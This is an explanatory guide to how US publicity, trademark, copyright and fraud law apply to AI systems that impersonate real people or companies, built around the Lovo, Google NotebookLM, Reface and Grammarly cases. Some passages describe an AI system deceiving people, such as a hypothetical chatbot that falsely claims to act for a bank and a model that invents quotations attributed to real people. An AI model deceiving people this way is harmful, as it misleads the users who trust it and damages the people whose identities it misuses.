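# Legal doctrines for AI systems that impersonate real people or companies

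## What is AI impersonation, and which laws apply to it?

AI impersonation means presenting an AI system or its output, without authority, as a real person or company, or as coming from or approved by one. It ranges from a song in a synthetic copy of a star's voice to a phone call in which a stranger sounds like the victim's son. No single body of law governs it. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a government study of realistic imitations of people, describes the subject as an overlap of privacy, unfair competition, consumer protection and fraud law that doesn't fit neatly under any of them.

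The same tools are legitimate when the person or company being imitated has authorized their use. After a stroke limited his speech, the singer Randy Travis used generative AI to release his first new song in over a decade. The recording is not an impersonation, no matter how synthetic the voice is, because Travis chose to make it.

### Five forms

Impersonation by AI comes in five forms, and one scheme can combine several.

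- A copied voice or face. A realistic computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's voice or appearance is a digital replica. The song "Heart on My Sleeve", which imitated the musicians Drake and The Weeknd, drew over fifteen million views on social media in April 2023. Neither musician had known of it before its release.
- A chatbot with a real person's name. An app might offer medical advice from a chatbot that bears the name and credentials of a living doctor. It needs no voice or picture, because the name alone brings the trust.
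- A system that poses as a company or its staff. In one fraud that the Copyright Office describes, criminals copied the faces and voices of people at a multinational firm and stole $25.6 million. That scheme used digital replicas too, but what persuaded the victim was the apparent authority of the firm.
- Invented text attributed to a real person or publisher. A model can produce a quotation that a named scientist never uttered, or an article that a named newspaper never ran. Often nobody intends this: a user asks for a source and the model makes one up.
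- A machine that passes as an unnamed human. A synthetic caller with a made-up first name takes no real person's identity, so this form stretches the definition. The person on the other end is wrong only about whether a human is speaking, and a separate group of laws deals with that mistake.

Official figures on the scale of AI impersonation exist mainly for fraud, and they measure it only roughly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, found that people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025 (FTC, 2026). Nearly $1 billion of that went to criminals posing as businesses, with the largest losses to those posing as banks. The total includes scams that didn't use AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses related to AI, but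 these figures cover every kind of AI-related crime, not only impersonation.

In the FBI's report, "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble, account for a little over $5 million. That is a small part of the reported losses, though scams using a relative's cloned voice get a lot of press attention. The true figure is probably higher, since many victims never report a fraud and some never learn that the voice was synthetic.

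### Three cases and four actors

Three invented cases show how differently the law can treat similar technology.

In Case A, a company runs an advertisement in the cloned voice of a famous singer who never agreed to it. The singer loses control of a valuable identity and probably loses a fee. Listeners may or may not believe that the singer endorses the product. The Copyright Office cites a similar real advertisement, for a dental plan, that used an AI version of the actor Tom Hanks.

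In Case B, a support chatbot claims to act for a bank it has no connection with, and a customer trusts what it says. The chatbot relies only on the bank's name and doesn't copy anyone's voice or face. The bank and the customer therefore have different grievances.

In Case C, someone clones a private person's voice and phones the person's relatives to ask for money. The relatives may lose their savings. The impersonated person loses nothing with a market price and may learn of the call only afterwards. The Copyright Office describes a similar call, in which a lawyer heard what seemed to be his son asking for $9,000 to post a bond.

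Up to four kinds of actor can be involved in each of these cases. The developer (called the "provider" in some statutes) trains and supplies the AI model. The deployer uses the model in a product or service. The user instructs the system to produce a particular output, and the platform hosts or spreads content made by others. In Case A, these might be an AI laboratory, a voice-cloning website, the advertiser's marketing staff and a social network. Which of them must pay for the harm is a separate and harder question.

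One company can also fill several roles, as Lovo allegedly did in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, a case before Judge Oetken (2025) in a New York federal court. Lovo sold a text-to-speech service. According to the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, people working for Lovo used screen names to approach them on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, and bought recordings for $1,200 and $400. The buyers told Lehrman that the recordings were for research only, and told Sage that they would stay inside the company. The actors say Lovo then cloned both voices and offered them to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". They discovered this when they heard a podcast partly narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice.

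On those facts, Lovo was a developer when it trained its voice generator, a deployer when it sold subscriptions, and a user when it put the clones into its own tutorials and promotional material. The podcast's makers, who had a paid subscription, were also users, and YouTube, where Lovo posted videos, was a platform. A company's role depends on what it does on a given occasion, so a claimant has to identify the act as well as the company. The case also shows that authority can be partial. Lehrman and Sage agreed to supply recordings, but they allege that Lovo went far beyond what they had agreed to.

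### Some legal vocabulary

In a civil claim, an injured person or company sues the alleged wrongdoer, usually for money. In a regulatory action, a public agency brings the case, as the FTC does under its 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies. An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or, less often, to take a particular action. Statutory damages are amounts set by statute, so the claimant doesn't have to prove the size of the loss. This would help the person in Case C, whose voice never had a market price.

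Some of the most useful decisions on AI impersonation are rulings on motions to dismiss. In this early US procedure, the defendant argues that the claim would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true, so the ruling proves no facts. In July 2025 Judge Oetken dismissed the actors' federal trademark claims and most of their copyright claims against Lovo, but allowed claims under New York's statutory voice right, its consumer-protection law and the alleged contracts to continue. Nobody has yet proved what Lovo did. The judge paused the case in May 2026 after the company filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, a form of liquidation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo listed assets of about $245,000, so even a strong claim against a small AI company may not be worth much.

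### What each family of law protects

The right of publicity, found mostly in US state law, lets people control the commercial use of their name, likeness, voice and other identifying features. Many other legal systems recognise a personality right, a wider right over one's identity that need not depend on commercial value. Case A fits these rights naturally, but Case C is hard to bring under any rule that requires commercial use, because a call begging for money doesn't advertise anything.

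Trademark law and passing off protect buyers from mistakes, and traders from the damage those mistakes do. The main US statute is the Lanham Act, which also covers false endorsement, meaning a false suggestion that someone approves of a product or is connected with it. Passing off is the common-law claim, used in Britain and India, against a misrepresentation that damages another's goodwill, which is the power of a name or reputation to attract customers. The bank in Case B has plenty of such goodwill, while the private person in Case C usually has none.

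Fraud and consumer-protection rules protect people from deception, no matter whose identity was used. They suit the relatives in Case C and the customer in Case B, who don't own the name or voice used to fool them.

Disclosure laws protect people's interest in knowing whether they are dealing with a machine. A bot-disclosure law requires an automated system, or whoever runs it, to reveal that it is not human. The duty covers only that fact, so the chatbot in Case B could announce in its first message that it is an AI and still lie about working for the bank.

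Labeling an imitation protects some of these interests but not others. Suppose the advertisement in Case A opened with a clear statement that the voice was an AI imitation and that the singer had no part in it. Reed Smith's *Rights of publicity*, a law firm's guide, notes that such a disclaimer could avoid liability under the Lanham Act and makes passing off harder to prove. A fraud claim would also be weaker, because fewer people would be deceived. The singer would still have an objection under publicity law, because the company used the voice without permission.

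*Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) makes a philosophical case for treating that as a wrong in itself. It argues that people have an interest in authority over the use of their own image, and that a deepfake can violate this interest without causing any harm, much as a trespasser wrongs a landowner without breaking anything. The argument relies on a hard example, a sexual deepfake that nobody but its maker could ever see, and Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will not share the intuition that it is wrong. Case A does not require as strong a claim, because the use is public and somebody profits from it.

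Legislators have been adding to these older families of law. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 11 new laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information worldwide in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Recent measures increasingly target specific harms, such as deepfakes, and place duties on platforms as well as on the people who make or share the content. The count excludes US state measures, so it misses much of the American law on digital replicas.

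### Why copyright rarely helps

Copyright seldom applies to a cloned voice. Copyright in a sound recording protects only the actual sounds fixed in it. Section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act lets others make an independent recording of different sounds, even if those sounds closely imitate the original. A voice clone that speaks new sentences produces new sounds, so it does not copy the recording, however exact the resemblance.

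Lehrman and Sage tried to get around this by listing the qualities that Lovo's software reproduced, among them pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness. Oetken replied that they were in effect seeking copyright in "their voices qua voices", which the law does not grant. Their copyright claims fared differently according to what Lovo had allegedly copied:

- Sage's claim over an extract from a real recording, which Lovo allegedly played in presentations and online videos, survived. That was ordinary copying.
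- The claim that Lovo infringed copyright by training its model on the recordings failed for the time being, because the complaint never explained what training involves. The judge gave the actors permission to try again.
- The claim over the clones' output failed, and, as Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) points out, without permission to amend it.
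- The claim that Lovo had contributed to infringement by its subscribers failed as well, since the actors had not shown that any subscriber reproduced an original recording.

So copyright may apply to how somebody built a clone, and it will cover a clip copied from a real recording. Oetken also left open the unusual case of a clone that reproduces an existing recording exactly, including its words. But copyright helps little in the three cases, because the singer in Case A and the private person in Case C object to words they never spoke, and Case B involves no copied voice. Even where someone has copied a real recording, the speaker may not own it. Voice actors' clients, for example, commonly own the recordings they pay for.

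Copyright law can even help the defendant. Some scholars argue that it should override state publicity claims against sound-alike recordings, because section 114 of the federal statute expressly permits them, and Reed Smith reports that some courts have agreed. Oetken did not accept this argument for New York's statute, because it protects a person's identity and not merely a property interest. The US Copyright Office recommended clarifying that section 114(b) does not conflict with laws against unauthorised voice replicas. If the argument succeeded in Case A, copyright law's permission to imitate a recording would also defeat the singer's state-law right in the voice.

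## When does US publicity law protect a name, face or voice?

The United States has no general federal right of publicity, so claimants depend on state law. They usually have to prove that the defendant used their recognizable identity, that the use brought the defendant a commercial advantage, that they didn't consent, and that they suffered harm. Harm is seldom hard to prove, since a claimant can point to the fee the defendant never paid. Most disputes are over what counts as using an identity and what counts as commercial.

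### New York and California

New York's right is statutory. Section 50 of the state's Civil Rights Law makes the unauthorized use a misdemeanor, and section 51 lets the person sue. Because New York courts recognize no common-law claim beside the statute, Oetken dismissed the Lovo actors' claims for unjust enrichment and conversion, and he gave the same reason as one ground for dismissing their unfair competition claim. California has both a statutory right, under section 3344 of its Civil Code, and a common-law right, and claimants often plead the two together.

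| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice of a living person | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity, however the defendant evokes it |
| Purpose of the use | Advertising or trade, within New York | Products, advertising or selling | The defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise" |
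| Consent that defeats the claim | Written | Prior | Any |
| Must the defendant know? | No, but knowledge allows extra damages | Yes | No |
| Harm | Not a separate element | Required, with a $750 minimum award | Required |

The knowledge requirement in section 3344 could matter a lot for AI developers, because a company may train a model on thousands of voices without knowing whose voice a given output resembles. Section 3344 also makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, which should discourage people with doubtful claims and small losses from suing.

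### From a hired singer to a synthetic voice

Courts had little trouble with photographs, because a picture of a person is plainly that person's likeness. Imitations were harder to judge, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, worked out the rules for them in three disputes over advertisements.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), Ford's advertising agency licensed a song that Bette Midler had recorded. When Midler declined to sing it for a commercial, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to "sound as much as possible like" the record. Section 3344 didn't cover the imitation, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's own. But the court held that advertisers commit a wrong under California common law when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

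In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), a radio commercial for corn chips used a singer who closely imitated Tom Waits, who refused on principle to do commercials. The Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation of his voice. It also approved jury instructions that distinguished a voice from a style. Under those instructions, people who knew Waits's voice had to believe he was singing, not just be reminded of him.

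*White v. Samsung* (1992) extended publicity rights furthest. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, where Vanna White turned the letters. White lost under section 3344 because a robot with mechanical features was not her "likeness", but the court let her common-law claim go to trial because the advertisement evoked her identity without using her name, voice or face. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting when the full court declined to rehear the case, objected that this gave celebrities control over anything that reminds people of them. A claim over a close voice clone doesn't have to rely on a rule as broad as the one in *White*, because the facts closely resemble those in *Midler*, but a claim over a cartoon avatar with a presenter's clothes and mannerisms might.

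None of these rulings depended on how the advertiser produced the imitation. In *Greene v. Google LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, former public-radio host David Greene alleges that Google gave his voice to the default male host in NotebookLM, a product that turns a user's documents into a podcast. Google argued that *Midler* was different because it involved a human mimic. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed in July 2026, reading *Midler* as a ruling about voice imitation in general.

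Breyer also rejected Google's argument that copyright law overrides Greene's state-law claims. He reasoned that the claims concerned NotebookLM's output, not the recordings that may have gone into it. A voice can't be fixed in a recording the way a particular performance can. A claim is weaker if it objects only to the reuse of a recorded performance. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law displaced a singer's claim over a licensed sample.

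The order only sent Greene's case back to state court, and nobody has yet decided whether the voice is his. Google says it comes from a paid actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. The same summary reports that the complaint relies on a forensic analysis with 53–60% confidence that Google trained the voice on Greene's recordings, which is not much better than even odds. Using a paid actor is not a defense in itself, since Ford also used a paid performer. Evidence that the resemblance was accidental would help Google. Weintraub Tobin's *The Sound of a Lawsuit* (2026) also predicts that the case will depend on the training data and on whether Google knew whose voice it was using.

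It is still unclear whether California's statute covers voice clones. Midler lost under section 3344 because the voice in the commercial belonged to someone else. A cloned voice doesn't belong to another person, which is a decent argument that the "voice" in the statute can only be the claimant's. The counterargument is that a clone produces new sounds that no person ever made. Breyer didn't have to decide between these two readings.

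### What the Lovo ruling decided

One trial judge, Oetken, has answered that question for New York. Lovo argued that the state had left living people out when it amended its law to cover digital replicas of dead people. Oetken reasoned that the legislature had no need to add living people, because New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could be a "portrait" under the statute. He added that "voice" is if anything broader than "picture" because it isn't tied to any medium. He also worried that a short audio sample could be used to make a clone that could say anything, forever.

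The rest of the publicity claim was easier for the actors:

- Recognition. Voice professionals signed declarations that they recognized the clones, and Lovo had itself advertised its voices as "practically indistinguishable" from the real ones. Selling them as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" made no difference, because Lovo had allegedly taken the whole voice.
- Use in New York. Lovo sold subscriptions to New Yorkers and didn't exclude the state from its online marketing.
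- Advertising or trade. Lovo used the clones in tutorials and promotional articles, and played Sage's real and cloned voices side by side in a pitch to investors that it later posted on YouTube.

Lovo raised no free-speech defense, so the ruling is no guide to how one would fare.

The contract claims survived because Lovo's people had promised in writing, in Fiverr's chat, that the recordings were for research or internal use. When Lehrman asked for a guarantee in 2020, before delivering anything, they replied, "The scripts will not be used for anything else". They told Sage in 2019 that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements and "will not require rights of any sort". Lovo argued that the chats were too incomplete to be a written contract and didn't identify the company. Oetken found that they covered the recordings, the price and the restrictions, and that a screen name can serve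 as a signature if its user means to be bound. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, saw the case as a reminder of the risks of not contracting properly with people a company doesn't employ.

The fraud claim over this broken promise failed. New York limits fraud damages to money actually lost, and Lovo had paid what it agreed to pay. The allegation that the company never meant to keep its promise also amounted only to a claim for breach of contract.

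The consumer-protection claim rests on Lovo's promise that paying subscribers would have full commercial rights in whatever they generated. If the clones violated section 50, those subscribers could be liable too, so they had bought something worth less than Lovo said. Although the subscribers were the ones deceived, Lehrman and Sage could sue because they competed with Lovo and said they had lost customers through the deception. This route is narrow, because the appeals court treated an earlier case, in which businesses had merely used models' photographs in their own publicity, as a private dispute. Oetken distinguished that case on the ground that Lovo resold the voices to the public.

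### When does time run out?

A claimant in New York has one year to sue under section 51. The year normally starts when the defendant first publishes the material, whether or not the claimant knows about it, and later copies of the same publication don't restart it. Lehrman and Sage sued on May 16, 2024, well over a year after Lovo had published much of the material, so a large part of their claim was too late under the ordinary rule.

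Oetken relied on an exception for republication, under which a separate publication on a new occasion restarts the one-year limit for suing. He wrote that "if the republication exception is applicable anywhere, it is here". The older cases involved fixed material, such as a photograph on a website or footage from a single commercial, whereas Lovo's software could generate new clips in the actors' voices and allegedly kept doing so well into the year before the suit.

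Without the exception, any company could quietly release a clone, wait a year and be safe from suit, even while it kept selling new speech in the same voice. But Oetken decided only that the actors might plausibly find facts to support the exception, and he didn't say whether every generated clip starts a new one-year period. The date Lovo withdrew the voices could also matter. After the actors' lawyers wrote to it in August 2023, Lovo replied that it had removed both voices and that sales were negligible; the actors say the voices stayed available.

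No court is likely to resolve these points in this case soon. The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, and Lovo moved to dismiss the complaint's copyright claim over AI training, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo's bankruptcy then paused the case, which canceled the June 16, 2026 hearing on that motion. Bloomberg Law reports that the company listed liabilities of $17,788, which can't include much for the actors' claims. There is no known settlement.

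### A face in an app

*Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* concerns Reface, an app that puts the user's face onto a celebrity's body in a photograph or film clip. Users choose the celebrity from a searchable catalogue. The free version stamps each result with "made with reface app", and removing the stamp costs $5.99 for a week or $36.99 for a lifetime subscription. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, appeared in the catalogue and sued under section 3344. He argued that the stamped clips were teasers for the paid version and that the paid version was itself a product made with his likeness.

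The case is unusual because the app replaces the celebrity's face with the user's. Young argues that his identity still attracted the customer. NeoCortext asked the trial judge to strike the claim under a California procedure meant to stop lawsuits that suppress free speech, and the judge refused.

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld that refusal in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc* (2024). The judges held that copyright law didn't override the claim, because Young objected to the use of his likeness in advertising, not to the circulation of the clips. They left open the defense that the app had transformed his likeness into something new. To meet the knowledge requirement at this stage, it was enough that NeoCortext had made its catalogue searchable by name and that the catalogue included Young's clips.

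That reasoning suits an app with a catalogue. It would be harder to apply to a general image model that can produce thousands of faces but has no list of them, because the company might say it never knew about a particular person. A takedown letter or an internal test using the person's name would weaken that claim. The Ninth Circuit's ruling is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts. It sent the case back to the trial court and remains the latest known decision.

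### A name on advice the person never gave

*Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) concerns the use of a name without a face or voice. Superhuman owns Grammarly, a writing assistant that it says 40 million people use each day. In August 2025 it launched Expert Review for paying customers. A user who uploaded a draft might see the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", a short biography of the investigative journalist, and then comments under Angwin's name such as "Sharpen the opening". Users could click for a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button to insert sample text. Superhuman had not asked Angwin for permission, and the complaint alleges that it had not asked hundreds of other writers either.

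Angwin heard about it from another journalist's article and sued on March 11, 2026, for a proposed nationwide class and a smaller group of New York residents. The complaint invokes New York's section 50, California's common-law right and unjust enrichment. New York's statute explicitly covers names, so Angwin doesn't face the dispute over resemblance that Greene does. She also doesn't have to prove that the advice was bad, because publicity law covers the use of her name to attract subscribers. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* does report, however, that one suggestion under her name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person, which could end a journalist's career.

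Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, calls the claims baseless. According to Particle.news' *Grammarly CEO Defends Scrapped Expert Review as Attribution, Not Impersonation*, his position is that the feature only credited its sources. This defense has some merit, since software that quotes Angwin's published advice and names the source is doing what a textbook does. But the complaint describes new advice that software generated and placed beside a user's own sentences, which is hard to call a citation. The check marks next to the experts' names probably weaken the defense further. Mehrotra also said the company dropped the feature because it was unpopular. If true, that would matter more to the size of the award than to liability.

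The unjust enrichment claim looks weaker, at least under New York law, given Oetken's view that the statute displaces it. Superhuman withdrew the feature on the day Angwin sued, but that doesn't undo the months of use. The case is before Judge John Koeltl in New York, and there is no known ruling on the merits as of December 2026.

### Where protection runs out

The Authors Guild notes that most states have a right of publicity but that a writer's remedies depend on where the writer lives. Expert Review illustrates this problem because it used hundreds of names from all over the country. It also used the names of dead people, whom section 50 doesn't cover, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act address some of these gaps for voices and appearances, and the Guild wants Congress to add names.

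Publicity law often protects people who aren't famous, but the rules vary by state. New York protects "any living person", and Lehrman and Sage were working actors whom few listeners could have named. Ohio and Pennsylvania protect only an identity that has commercial value. California's statute, section 3344, covers anyone, but the *Midler* rule on imitation requires a widely known voice. An unknown Californian whose voice is cloned therefore needs a court to accept that the statute covers clones.

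Even then, one person may recover too little to justify a lawsuit. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* found obscure academics alongside Stephen King in Expert Review. Few of those academics would sue alone over a feature that cost subscribers $12 a month, and Angwin's complaint gives this as a reason to allow a class action.

The commercial requirement excludes many more uses. New York's statute doesn't cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, partly to avoid conflict with the First Amendment. It also doesn't cover purely malicious uses, such as a student cloning a teacher's voice to humiliate the teacher, because they don't involve advertising or trade.

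### The singer and the phone call

Case A, the advertisement in a famous singer's cloned voice, is about as strong as a publicity claim gets. In New York the singer would show that the company used her voice in an advertisement there without her written consent. She should sue within a year of the first broadcast, because the republication exception usually doesn't apply to a single fixed commercial. In California she could rely on *Midler* almost directly, and *Waits* suggests that a jury may punish an advertiser who knew she would refuse. The company's best defense would be to argue that the voice only resembles hers and that people who know her singing would not take it for her.

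Case C, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to beg the person's relatives for money, mostly falls outside these rules because the call is probably not commercial enough for section 50 or section 3344. California's common law is less clear, because it covers a use to the defendant's advantage "commercially or otherwise", and the money is an advantage. No ruling discussed here has applied it to such a call, however, and a private person's voice would not meet the *Midler* requirement of being widely known. The relatives have no publicity claim, since the right belongs to the person whose voice the caller used.

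The company that supplied the clone is a more promising defendant, if anyone can identify it. If the company had put the private person's voice in a catalogue for subscribers, as Lovo allegedly did with its actors' voices, its own use would be commercial whatever the caller did later. If the caller instead uploaded a voicemail to a general cloning tool, the claim against the company is much harder to make, because it never chose that voice or advertised with it.

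## When does an AI imitation confuse the public about source or endorsement?

A trademark claimant has to show that buyers would probably think a person or company made the product, approved it or had some other connection with it, whereas a publicity claim can succeed even when nobody is fooled. The main federal provision for people is section 43(a) of the Lanham Act. Performers often plead it alongside their state-law claims because it applies in every state and doesn't require a registered trademark. The Lovo actors also brought a section 43(a) claim, but lost on it.

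### What a claimant has to prove

Section 43(a)(1)(A) creates a claim for false association, which includes false endorsement. As Oetken described it, the claimant must first have a protectable mark, or something that works like one, and then show a likelihood of confusion. The defendant must also have used the mark in commerce, which is rarely disputed when a company has put someone's voice in an advertisement.

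The statute defines a mark as a word, name, symbol or device that identifies the source of goods or services. Courts have long applied this definition to people as well as brands. Federal courts in New York have allowed claims over Bruce Lee's picture on T-shirts and over a Woody Allen lookalike in advertisements. In 2008 a federal appeals court accepted that the voice of John Facenda, a sports broadcaster, could also qualify as a mark.

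False advertising is a separate claim under section 43(a)(1)(B) and doesn't require a mark. The claimant has to show that a statement in advertising was false or misleading about the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of goods or services, that it mattered to buyers, and that it caused the claimant to lose sales or goodwill. The court presumes that a literally false statement deceived people, but the claimant needs evidence of deception if the statement is only misleading.

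Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage tried this route against Lovo and failed at almost every stage. They argued that selling the clones as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman" was false, but Lovo had openly advertised the voices as clones of real actors. Lovo's promise of "commercial rights" may well have been false, but Oetken held that it concerned licensing, not the qualities of the voices. He treated the allegation that Lovo had implied a partnership with the actors as a restated false-association claim. The actors also had trouble showing injury because, as Tushnet notes, they blamed their losses on a cheap substitute, not on anything untrue in Lovo's advertising. A company that sold synthetic narration as the work of a live actor would be easier to sue.

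Deceived consumers can't bring either claim, because courts reserve section 43(a) for people and firms with a commercial interest to protect. In Case B, where a chatbot falsely claims to act for a bank, the bank can sue under the Lanham Act, but the customer who trusted the chatbot has to sue under a different law.

### The singer's case, factor by factor

Federal courts in New York judge confusion with eight factors from *Polaroid v. Polarad*, a 1961 dispute between a camera company and an electronics firm. Judge Colleen McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant’s Partial Motion to Dismiss*, listed them in a case about AI-generated news articles. Judges developed the factors to compare two similar brand names, so they have to adapt them when the "mark" is a person. Suppose that the advertisement in Case A, with the famous singer's cloned voice, is for a pair of headphones:

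- Strength of the mark. For a person, this means how well the likely buyers recognize her. A famous singer does well here, though less so if the headphones are aimed at people who never listened to her.
- Similarity. The court compares the voice in the advertisement with her real voice. A good clone is nearly identical.
- Proximity of the products. Music and headphones are different products, but the same people buy both. The connection would be weaker if the company sold lawnmowers.
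- Bridging the gap. This factor is about whether the claimant is likely to enter the defendant's market. If she already endorses audio equipment, listeners have more reason to assume there was a deal.
- Actual confusion. Messages from fans who thought she had recorded the commercial would help, and so would a survey. She doesn't strictly need either, since confusion only has to be likely.
- The defendant's good faith. The company picked her voice on purpose, presumably because people know it. If she had already turned down an offer, as Bette Midler did, the choice would look worse.
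- Quality of the defendant's product. This can cut both ways, because bad headphones would do more damage to her reputation but good ones make her endorsement more believable.
- Sophistication of the buyers. People half-listen to commercials, and few would investigate who was speaking before buying cheap headphones. Buyers of expensive studio equipment might take more care.

Nearly every factor favors the singer, but courts don't simply count them. McMahon repeated the usual warning that the test "is not mechanical". The factors only help courts judge whether consumers are likely to be confused.

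The singer also doesn't have to prove that the company meant to confuse anyone. Oetken pointed out that the Lanham Act doesn't require knowledge or intent, so bad faith is only evidence. A company that didn't know whose voice it was using might escape liability under California's section 3344, but under section 43(a) its ignorance helps with only one of eight factors.

The Ninth Circuit uses eight factors from *AMF v. Sleekcraft*, a 1979 case between two speedboat makers. Seven match the New York list, and the eighth, whether the two sides use the same marketing channels, replaces product quality. In celebrity cases, the court also adapts the proximity factor by considering whether the claimant's fame is related to the product. For example, a singer's fame would easily qualify as related to headphones.

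The difference between the lists probably wouldn't change the result in Case A. The Ninth Circuit accepted a false-endorsement claim on similar facts in the Tom Waits case because, as Cravens and Stott explain in *Who Owns an AI Celebrity* (2026), listeners could believe that Waits had performed in the commercial or approved it. But the court struck out the jury's separate $100,000 award under the Lanham Act because the damages for his publicity claim already covered the same harm. A singer who wins on both grounds may not get much more money than one who wins on publicity alone.

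Suppose the commercial opens with a clear announcement that the voice is AI. The singer is just as famous and the clone is just as close, so the first two factors don't change. The announcement mostly affects actual confusion, since fewer listeners will think she recorded it. It also gives the company some evidence of good faith.

A listener can know that a voice is synthetic and still assume that the singer licensed it. Cravens and Stott note that James Earl Jones let Lucasfilm recreate his Darth Vader voice with AI, and that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs runs a marketplace where creators can license voices such as Michael Caine's. The more common these deals become, the less people can learn from a bare "AI voice" label about whether the star approved. The company would do much better to state that the singer had nothing to do with the advertisement, but it would then lose the benefit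 of using her voice.

If the company instead clones someone nobody has heard of, the mark has almost no strength and the other factors hardly matter. Even if the clone is perfect, listeners won't think a person is endorsing headphones if they don't know who the person is. Professional models whose photographs appeared in strip club advertisements have had a similar problem. Oetken cites two such cases, from 2021 and 2023, in which the federal appeals court in New York accepted that false-endorsement claims exist but ruled against the models because they hadn't shown likely confusion.

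An audiobook narrator might be unknown to the public but familiar to every audiobook producer in the country. If a company used a clone of the narrator's voice to sell recording software to those producers, the narrator could have a decent claim, because only recognition by the likely buyers counts.

### How a survey proves confusion

Claimants often use surveys to show what buyers think. An expert recruits people who might buy the product and plays them the commercial. In one standard format, named after a 1976 case about Ever-Ready lamps, the interviewer asks open questions about who made or approved the product and then why the person thinks so. The second answer matters because someone could name the singer only as the first celebrity who comes to mind.

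Some people will guess that a celebrity was involved no matter what they hear, so the expert needs a control group that hears the same commercial except for the feature said to cause the confusion. If 34% of the people who hear the clone think the singer approved the headphones, and 12% of those who hear another voice read the same script think so too, net confusion is 22%. Courts often treat a net figure of 15% or more as good evidence of confusion and one below 10% as evidence against it, but there is no fixed threshold.

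The control is hard to choose in a dispute over a voice clone. A flat, robotic voice would differ from the clone in quality as well as identity, so it would exaggerate the effect. A clone of an unknown singer with a similar range would be a fairer comparison. Testing a label is easier because the expert can add the announcement to the same commercial for half of the group.

Survey answers can also reflect people's beliefs about the law. Many people probably assume that a company always needs permission to use a celebrity's voice, so they would say that a singer approved a commercial even if nothing about it suggested a deal. If a court counts those answers as evidence of confusion, the claim depends partly on how much the public knows about publicity rights. Follow-up questions can identify these people, but the judge still has to decide how to treat their answers.

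### Why the Lovo actors lost

Oetken dismissed Lehrman and Sage's false-association claim at the first step, before the case reached a survey, but he rejected two of Lovo's arguments. Lovo argued that the Lanham Act can't protect a voice alone, but Oetken saw no reason to exclude voices when courts already protect faces. Lovo also argued that the actors weren't celebrities. Oetken replied that a person doesn't have to be a celebrity, as long as enough consumers would recognize them for confusion to arise. The actors' allegation that their voices were well known in their trade was enough on that point at this stage.

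The actors lost this part of the case because Oetken held that their voices were protectable "only to the extent that they function primarily as source identifiers", and not to the extent that they were the product being sold. The actors' clients paid for narration in a certain tone and style, and Lovo's subscribers paid for much the same. Oetken found nothing in the complaint to suggest that people treated the voices mainly as brands. It didn't describe the usual evidence for this, such as advertising spending, consumer studies or press coverage. He acknowledged in a footnote that Lovo had barely developed the deciding argument.

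He relied on a 1990 decision about Babe Ruth. A publisher had put three photographs of Ruth in a baseball calendar, and his daughters sued. Although everyone knew who Ruth was, they lost because the photographs showed buyers what was in the calendar, not who had made it.

This distinction may not work for people. Oetken himself quotes Jennifer Rothman's "Navigating the Identity Thicket", a 2022 law review article, which argues that with a personal mark the sign and the thing it stands for "merge". The word "Ford" is separate from the company that makes the cars, whereas Midler's voice identifies her and is also part of her. On this view, a person's voice is always both sign and product, so it makes little sense to ask which it mainly is.

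Oetken accepted this for celebrities, whose cases he treated as something of an exception, but refused to extend it to Lehrman and Sage because they use their voices in ways "clearly separable from their identities and personalities". This is the weakest part of the opinion, because people who buy a Tom Waits album are also paying for a recording of a voice, and Waits could still sue Frito-Lay. If selling recordings makes a voice separable from its owner, Oetken's reasoning would exclude most singers as well as the actors.

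Lovo's use of the voices makes the result easier to defend. It sold them under invented names for customers to use in their own videos. A subscriber who chose "Kyle Snow" to narrate a training video had no reason to think that Paul Lehrman was vouching for anything. Frito-Lay, by contrast, used an imitation of Waits to recommend corn chips. Tushnet makes a related point about the celebrity cases, that endorsement is arguably the service a celebrity's identity stands for in an advertisement. Lovo also used the clones in its own promotional material, but presented them as samples of its product.

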